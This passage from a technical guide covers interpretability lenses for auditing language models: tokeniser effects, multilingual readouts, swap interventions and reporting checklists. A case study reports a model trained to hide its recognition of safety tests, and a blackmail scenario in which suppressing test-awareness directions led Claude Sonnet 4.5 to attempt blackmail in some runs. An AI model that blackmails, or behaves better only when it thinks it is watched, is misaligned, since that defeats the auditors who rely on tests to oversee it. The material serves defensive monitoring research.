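Using a shared list also means assuming that the best label for a concept is the same word in every model. In July 2026, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, fitted a J-lens to Qwen3.6-27B and found Chinese tokens that seem to name what the model is doing with a text. The token 什么意思 ("what does this mean") and three similar ones ranked high on jokes, crossword clues and lines of verse with no context. After one line of verse, they appeared just before "poem" and "song". When the researchers told the model at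 the start of the prompt that the text was a poem, the Chinese tokens mostly disappeared.

English needs several words for this idea, so an ordinary English vocabulary has no row for it. The researchers tested whether the directions matter by subtracting them from the hidden states and generating 50 answers per prompt. The model then recognised puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay less often, while subtracting the direction of a random token had little or no effect. When a user wrote that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, the model normally explained the pun, but with the directions subtracted it listed the health benefits of eggs.

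The token 大概率 ("most likely") appeared on open questions, such as where John went after he ran out of pencils. On five such prompts, the model committed to a single answer in fewer than 12% of runs and otherwise listed several possibilities. Subtracting the direction made it commit much more often. In one case, it answered simply that John went to the stationery store.

The evidence that the model uses these directions is decent but imperfect. Removing a direction from the hidden state generally did not change how the model read ambiguous text. The researchers had to subtract more of the direction than was present, using the greatest strength at which the answers stayed coherent, and this may disturb other things too. A search for more such tokens over many kinds of text, from news to mathematics, found only a handful. The researchers suspect that the vocabulary limits how many there are.

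An English word list therefore understates what the lens can read in Qwen. The auditor should compare the same concepts across models, but choose label words for each model from its own single tokens. For hedging, the label might be 大概率 in Qwen and "probably" in a model with mostly English tokens. These words may not be equally good labels, so the auditor should test each one on texts where the concept is certainly present.

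Like "safeguard", a long Chinese token can pass the single-token test and still make a poor label. GPT-OSS-120B has a single token for 植物百科通, but Miyashita's method flagged it as a glitch token. Models handle glitch tokens abnormally, usually because those tokens hardly ever appeared in their training text.

### Five small models

A 2026 experiment by an independent researcher shows how hard it is to separate the effects of a tokeniser from those of the rest of the model. The researcher fitted a J-lens to each of five small models on the same 100 Wikipedia texts, then asked the models 90 multi-hop questions. For the questions a model got right, the researcher checked whether the lens could read the intermediate step and whether swapping that step for another changed the answer to match.

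| Model | Parameters | Right answers | Step readable | Swap changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7 of 90 | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 15 of 90 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 8 of 90 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 28 of 90 | 14 of 28 | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B, base version | 1.7 billion | 37 of 90 | 26 of 37 | 18 of 37 (49%) |

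Swaps worked in none of 22 attempts in GPT-2 and in 32 of 73 attempts in Qwen3. If GPT-2 had the same success rate as Qwen3, 22 failures in a row would happen about three times in a million, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

GPT-2's smaller vocabulary may have contributed to its failed swaps, but a lack of single-token names can't explain them all. In 13 of the 22 GPT-2 cases, the lens could read the intermediate step, so the concept had a token, yet the swap failed. The tokeniser might still matter indirectly, by affecting how the model learned to represent words. The J-lens may also fit GPT-2 badly, as in the failed replication.

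The researcher concludes that modern pretraining, rather than size or instruction tuning, explains the difference in success rates. The evidence on instruction tuning is good, because the base version of Qwen3 1.7B had no such training and the highest success rate. The evidence on size is weaker. Success did not rise with size within either family, but every Qwen3 model is larger than both GPT-2 models, so a size threshold between 355 and 600 million parameters would produce the same results. Data, architecture and tokeniser all changed between 2019 and 2025, as the researcher acknowledges, and two families are too few to separate their effects. The models were also given different tests, since no question was answered correctly by all five.

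Testing more model families would help, and it would take little work because Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 models, including Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen models. Its developers warn that it is easy to intervene too strongly when swapping concepts in smaller models, where swapping at fewer layers was enough. Using the same swap settings for every model can therefore create a difference between small and large models that comes from the settings.

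### Does Llama 2 work through English?

The choice of words can also decide what a study concludes about a single model. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, processes other languages through English. In one task the model was given four French words with their Chinese translations and had to translate a fifth, such as "fleur" into 花 ("flower"). In another it repeated a word, and in a third it filled a blank in a sentence. The team applied the logit lens at the last token and compared the probabilities of the correct word and its English equivalent.

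In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first 40. The English word was more probable from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word was more probable in the last ten. The team avoided the tuned lens because it would have hidden any intermediate English stage.

Many tokens belong to more than one language. "An", for example, is a word in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore started from Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2 and have a single-token English translation, which gave them 139 words. They translated these into German, French and Russian, and dropped any translation that began with the same token as the English word, such as the French "photographier" for "photograph".

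Most of the remaining German and Russian words were not single tokens, so the team counted every token that could start the word:

P(language) = Σ p(t), over all tokens t that can begin the word in that language.

For "flower", the sum includes the probabilities of "f", "fl" and "flow", with and without a leading space. This counts the word even when the model writes it as several tokens, but it also counts probability that belongs to other words, since "f" could begin "fake".

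These rules affect how informative the result is in each language. Every English word was a single token by design, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. When a Russian word is not a single token, the lens can score only its first piece, so English could lead because its labels are better, even if the model is not biased towards English.

Chinese is the fairest test, because the Chinese word and its English equivalent each have their own token. The English word was still more probable in the middle layers on translation and on filling blanks, so the tokeniser cannot explain the whole effect. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker where a language has its own tokens. Their Estonian data do not fit this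 well, because Llama 2 has a single token for only one of 99 Estonian words, yet on the repetition task Estonian overtook English in the middle layers too.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* measures how closely Llama 2's hidden states align with the tokens' directions, relative to how closely those directions align with each other. In the largest model, this figure was about 20% through most of the layers and rose to 30% only in the last ones, so most of the hidden state is unrelated to any particular word. The paper concludes that Llama 2 works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, rather than in English itself.

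### What later studies of other families found

The English stage varies a great deal between models. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) repeated the tests in Japanese. Llama still passed through an English stage, while Swallow, a Llama model with further training on Japanese, gave Japanese words a noticeable probability in its middle layers. LLM-jp, which was trained on both Japanese and English text, showed almost no English when it repeated Japanese words or filled blanks. The training data are the likely cause, but a developer who wants a model to write good Japanese may also give it a tokeniser with more whole Japanese words, so training data and tokenisers tend to change together.

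*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that Gemma-2-27b went through English most and that Aya-23-35B, a more multilingual model, did so less. Gemma 2's vocabulary is among the largest, which suggests that a large vocabulary alone does not prevent an English stage. The models went through English mostly for nouns and verbs. On a Dutch prompt, Llama 3.1 70B had "growing" in its hidden states several tokens before it wrote the Dutch word "kweken". The study separately marked words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water", in its results. This is better than dropping them, because readers can see how much of the effect depends on them.

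*Getting More from Less* (2024) is harder to interpret. It reports finding no English in the middle layers of Qwen1.5, but it also reports that all the models in its main experiment produced English before the target language. It limited that experiment to Chinese, Japanese and Russian because shared first tokens cause errors in languages that look more like English.

Comparing only English and the target language can miss a third language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) looked at the top five logit lens tokens while three models worked on reasoning tasks in Japanese and English. Qwen-3 and Swallow showed many Chinese tokens, while CAT-Thinking showed mostly Japanese ones from the early layers. The paper calls such readings suggestive, not causal. Japanese and Chinese also share many characters, so a short token may belong to either language.

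### What to report

A reader can tell a tokeniser effect from a model difference only if the study gives enough detail. The following items are easy to record.

1. **The concept list, fixed before anyone runs a tokeniser.** If the researcher writes the list while looking at one model's vocabulary, that model will have better coverage.

2. **Each model's label words.** Give the exact form, including the leading space, and the language, along with the number of concepts that have no usable word.

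3. **The result for every concept in every model.** Readers can then work out the scores for all three designs themselves, and recompute the shared list when someone adds another model.

4. **The candidates in the ranking.** State the vocabulary size, and give ranks among a common set of words as well as among all tokens.

5. **How each lens was set up.** Give the texts used to fit it, the layers it read and the strength of any swap.

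6. **One measure that needs no label words.** A probe trained on the same texts for both models is the simplest choice. If the probes do equally well and the label words do not, the names are the likely cause.

7. **The languages in the readout.** If many of the top tokens are in a language that the list leaves out, the list is probably missing concepts.

A gap that remains on the shared list, with common candidates and with a probe, probably reflects a difference between the models. If it appears only on the full list, it is mostly due to the tokenisers. In that case, the auditor needs a method that can read longer names, and the weaker result is little evidence about which model is safer.

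## Testing whether a reading can be trusted

Suppose a lens ranks "fake" high while a model processes a safety test. The model may have recognised the test, but the word may also rank high because it occurs in the text, because the word list was long, or because the researcher read twenty layers and reported the best one. The checks below rule out these other explanations, starting with the easiest check.

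### Control words

A control list shows how often words score high for reasons unrelated to the concept. It needs as many words as the concept list, and they should be about as common. To match the words, a researcher can record each label word's average lens probability on neutral texts and pick an unrelated word with a similar average. For example, if "fake" averages 0.00020, "lemon" at 0.00019 is a suitable match.

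The reading fails the check if the control list also gets more hits on the suspicious transcripts. Suppose a deception list has a word in the top ten for 30 of 100 suspicious transcripts and 5 of 100 harmless ones, and the control list has one for 27 and 4. Almost any list would then have done about as well, perhaps because the suspicious transcripts are longer. Only two of the deception list's 25 extra hits could be due to deception.

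Other kinds of prompts and other versions of the model can also serve as controls. Gurnee and colleagues counted words such as "fake", "fraud" and "secretly" in readings from four versions of one model. Three versions came from successive stages of training that taught the model to cheat on coding tasks. At the start of the answers to 40 ordinary coding prompts, the readings from these three contained many of the words, while those from the clean version contained essentially none. On other kinds of prompts, the words didn't appear in the readings from any version. Word frequency can't explain these differences, since the word list was the same throughout.

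### Several word lists

Two careful people will choose different label words for the same concept, and a finding that holds for only one of their lists mostly reflects the words on that list. The remedy is to pool all the acceptable words, draw perhaps twenty random lists, each half the size of the pool, score them all on the same texts, and report the median and the range.

If the AUCs range from 0.70 to 0.75 across word lists, the choice of words hardly matters. If they range from 0.50 to 0.75, one or two words probably account for the whole signal and are worth identifying. Reporting only the best list is misleading because it can show a signal where none exists. For example, if twenty unrelated lists each had a true AUC of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.04, the best of them would score about 0.57 on average.

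### A probe that needs no words

A linear probe trained on labelled examples shows whether the concept can be read at all at that layer and position. The simplest probe's direction is the average hidden state with the concept minus the average without it. A probe should be tested on texts from a different source than those used to build it.

If the probe succeeds and the words fail, the words are the likely problem, for one of the reasons given in an earlier section. If both fail, the concept may not be readable there, or the labels may be wrong. If the words succeed and a reasonable probe fails, the result is suspicious, because the word list may be picking up the topic or format of the texts.

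*J-Space* (2026), a blog post that explains the J-lens, notes that a probe shows only that information can be decoded, not that the model uses it. Word scores have the same weakness. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the hidden state.

### Swapping one word for another

The usual intervention is the swap, whose formula an earlier section gave. With a strength α, normally 1, it can also be written as

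h′ = h + α (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s).

Here v_s and v_t are the lens directions of the source and target words, and c_s and c_t are the amounts of v_s and v_t in the hidden state h, measured with the pseudoinverse.

Suppose the hidden state is (3, 1, 5), the source direction is (1, 0, 0) and the target direction is (1, 1, 0). The state contains 2 of the source and 1 of the target, so c_s − c_t = 1 and the swap gives (3, 2, 5). The third number stays the same because both directions are zero there. The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap between the two directions. Plain dot products would have given 3 for the source and 4 for the target, making the target look more present than the source.

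Gurnee and colleagues used swaps to find out which part of a concept's representation affects what the model reports. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in the hidden states, the model named rugby.

They then took the vector that the model forms when asked to talk about a concept, minus the average over 100 other concepts. An earlier section described how they split it into a weighted sum of 16 word directions, with only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. They repeated the swaps with each part, rescaled so that every edit had the same size:

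| What the swap used | Target among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 88% |
| The part of the concept vectors made of word directions | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on word directions. The later layers might have used the edit to rebuild the concept in word form, so the team held the relevant lens coordinates at their values from an unedited run. The success rate with the rest then fell to zero.

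This test favours the lens, because the model has to output a word and the J-lens consists of directions that make it output words. A second, less circular test used 90 prompts with an unstated intermediate step. The team built a probe for the step from examples and split it the same way, but now counted a swap only if the matching answer ranked first. Swaps succeeded in 61% of trials with the word part, 60% with the raw J-lens vectors and 28% with the rest. The last figure fell to 6% when the team held the word part fixed. Word directions therefore carry much of the information the model uses to reason, although they make up a small share of the hidden state.

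### When a swap fails, and when it succeeds too easily

Gurnee and colleagues' swapping experiment covered months and animals as well as countries and number words. Across all four groups, the answer for the swapped-in word ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Swaps tended to fail when the source word was weak in the hidden state before the swap. They measure this by the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the word's lens direction, which they call workspace loading.

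The size of the edit is proportional to c_s − c_t, so the swap changes almost nothing if the hidden state contains little of either word. A word may load weakly because no single token matches the model's own representation, as Gurnee and colleagues also suggested for the number words. A failed swap of a weakly loaded word is nearly uninformative, so the researcher should measure the loading first and try the swap only where it is large enough for the edit to have an effect.

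The result also depends on the task. Given a Spanish passage, with "Spanish" swapped for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. A researcher who tried only the continuation would have concluded that the model does not use the word.

A successful swap can also be misleading. The direction for "France" may contain some of the direction for "Paris", so that swapping countries directly swaps their capitals, with no reasoning in between. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the final answers as well as the intermediate steps and compared the layers at which each edit worked. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the answer swap had worked just as well at the same layers, the experiment would have provided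 little evidence of reasoning. Swaps along random directions are also a necessary control, because any large enough edit can disturb an answer.

### The "gcd" experiment

The MATS researchers who found the Chinese tokens in Qwen3.6-27B also found a word that was right about the model's method but useless as a handle on it. They gave the model prompts such as "The lcm of 27 and 90 is", where the lcm is the least common multiple, the smallest number that both divide. One way to compute it is to multiply the numbers and divide by their greatest common divisor, or gcd:

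lcm(27, 90) = 27 × 90 / 9 = 270.

The token "gcd" appeared in the J-lens on every least common multiple question tested, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. The token may reflect the method the model used, or only an association, since "gcd" and "lcm" often occur together in mathematical text. Intervening on the J-lens direction for "gcd" had no causal effect, so it did not settle which explanation is right.

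The researchers built a vector for each value of the divisor by averaging the last-token hidden states over 20 prompts with that value, then subtracting the average over all values. When they replaced the vector for 9 with the vector for 3, the model gave the lcm of 27 and 90 as 810, which is 27 × 90 / 3. Random damage would be unlikely to produce exactly the number that the formula predicts. The averages may include other things that go with the divisor, and the researchers don't claim that this formula is the model's only method, but the model clearly uses something close to it.

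The word "gcd" identified the computation, but locating it took the example vectors. The label word couldn't locate it because the model needs the divisor's value, and the token names only the kind of quantity. Similarly, if an auditor finds "sabotage" in a readout, subtracting the direction of that word may leave the plan intact, so a null result doesn't prove that there was no plan. The auditor can use the word to decide which examples to collect.

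### A complete case: does the model think it is being tested?

Models that recognise a safety test may behave better in it than they would in use, so auditors want to detect when a model recognises a test, even if it doesn't say so. Checking any detector is hard because nobody knows which prompts the model recognised. Donnelly and colleagues solved this with the model described in the first section, which shows that it has recognised a test with a § sign.

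They first trained the model on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on edited answers so that it kept adding the sign but stopped discussing tests in its reasoning. They fitted every detector on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant.

The trained model used the sign in 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and in 14.8% on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. When the system prompt stated that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% everywhere, so the sign depends on how the model interprets its situation. But it tracked exam-like questions, which the original model often remarks on (rank correlation 0.42), rather than suspicions about the user's intentions (−0.09). On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate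 was only 5.0%. The sign is therefore a good label for "this looks like an exam question" but a poor one for "someone is checking whether I misbehave", which is what auditors worry about most.

The longest word list, or bucket, has 46 evaluation words, including "test", "benchmark", "graded" and "fake". The opposite bucket has 23 deployment words, including "user", "customer" and "real". The best readout subtracts the deployment score from the evaluation score, using the calculation from an earlier section.

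Smaller buckets contain one to three written forms of "evaluation" and "deployment". Another bucket follows Anthropic's earlier work and contains only "fictional" and "simulation". The control bucket has 100 everyday words such as "recipe", "bicycle" and "kettle".

These are the AUCs at the last position before the reasoning begins. BBH is a set of reasoning puzzles, and EvalAwareBench and Triggers contain prompts with planted hints of a test.

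| Readout | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lists, evaluation minus deployment | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Anthropic's words | 0.676 | 0.542 | 0.519 | 0.446 | 0.531 |
| Best probe, from reasoning that mentions tests | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Probe from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
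| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |
| The oracle's question put to the original model | 0.431 | 0.196 | 0.294 | 0.512 | 0.362 |

**Controls.** The control bucket is a poor match for the other lists. It has 50 times as many words as Anthropic's list, and "kettle" is surely rarer than "test". The deployment list is half as long as the evaluation list but contains very common words such as "help". A constant offset doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on how the cases rank against each other. But a word like "test" also rises on ordinary programming questions, and a control word like "kettle" will not cancel that increase.

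Flaws in the test texts can make a reading look more accurate than it is. Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. The long word lists score 0.975 on BBH at the first token of the prompt, which would look like excellent detection without the check on the first word. On the other three sets, the median AUC is 0.657 for the long lists, 0.562 for the oracle and 0.527 for the best probe.

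**Alternative lists.** The two word-based readouts in the table use the same lens, layers and position, but their medians differ by 0.186. The long lists were the best of 22 readouts on these four datasets, so they would probably do worse on a fifth.

The best probe scored 0.661. For comparison, Donnelly and colleagues tested 12 neutral directions with the same choice of layers. These averaged 0.523, but their 95th percentile was 0.692, so a neutral direction can match a trained one by chance. The long word lists score slightly above that 95th percentile, but a fair test would compare them with the best of 22 readouts from unrelated words.

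Even the best result in the table is weak in practice. If scores on WildChat follow two bell curves of equal width, as far apart as an AUC of 0.821 implies, a threshold that falsely flags 10% of conversations without the sign catches about half of those with it. Among 1,000 conversations, that gives about 75 correct alarms and 85 false ones.

**Interventions.** The probe built from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", was close to useless for reading, with a median of 0.485. Yet adding its direction to the hidden states raised the rate of § signs on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%. The direction changes the model's behavior but doesn't reveal its state, which is the reverse of the "gcd" result. A strong intervention may put the model into a state that ordinary prompts never produce.

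Gurnee and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 on the blackmail scenario described earlier, which is a test, and removed the lens directions of a few dozen tokens such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". They had selected these tokens from the readouts on the same six prompts. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs.

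In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts how much this shows. Removing the directions may simply stop the model from writing "test", and a model that hasn't written it is more likely to carry on as if the situation were real. Forbidding the same words only at the output, with the hidden states intact, would test this explanation.

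Nanda still expects some real effect, and there is some evidence for one. In the roughly 52 unedited runs where the model didn't mention a test, it never attempted blackmail. At the later rate of 7%, we would expect about four attempts in that many runs, and would see none only about 2% of the time. This suggests a real effect but doesn't prove one, because the silent runs may differ from the others in other ways. Nanda would raise his probability "by a moderate amount" if the J-lens showed recognition of a test that the model hadn't mentioned, which seems sensible.

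### Nanda's replication on an open model

Nanda and two MATS researchers had an advance draft of the paper and repeated parts of it on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. They fitted J on 25 sequences of 128 tokens each.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to keep a concept in mind | Moderate success |
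| Steps in another language | Worked for both reading and swapping |
| Recognising misspelt words | Worked |
| Associations | Low scores, but related words ranked high |
| Facts that need an intermediate step | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the step |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

The test for intermediate steps failed on pairs like France and Paris, as described above. Nanda's explanation is that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy to need a separate step. He suggests that the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may come from mistakes in the replication or from using a weaker model. The "gcd" experiment, on the same model, suggests another possible reason for the arithmetic failure, which is that the model holds the numbers in directions that don't match its number tokens.

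Nanda accepts the central claim that models keep intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read. He expects the J-lens to be good for suggesting hypotheses but less good for confirming them, and to raise many false alarms. This seems a fair reading of the evidence. The replication is more informative than a single striking example, because a reader who knows the answer will notice the layers that show it and overlook the layers that show nothing. In the example from *J-Space*, "spiders" ranked first at layers 22 to 24 of the small model Gemma 3 4B on a question about the animal that spins webs.

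### Reporting checklist

1. Give the word list in its exact written forms, and say whether anyone had seen the test texts before choosing it.
2. Give the control list, how you matched it, and its score on the same texts.
3. State how many lists, layers and positions you tried, and report the median and range as well as the best.
4. Report a probe on texts from another source, and the best score that unrelated directions reach with the same choice of layers.
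5. Check whether something trivial, such as the first word or the length of the text, predicts the label.
6. For a swap, report the loading of the source word, the strength, the layers and the task, along with the results for random directions and for swapping the answer itself.
7. Report the false alarms on ordinary texts at the threshold you intend to use.
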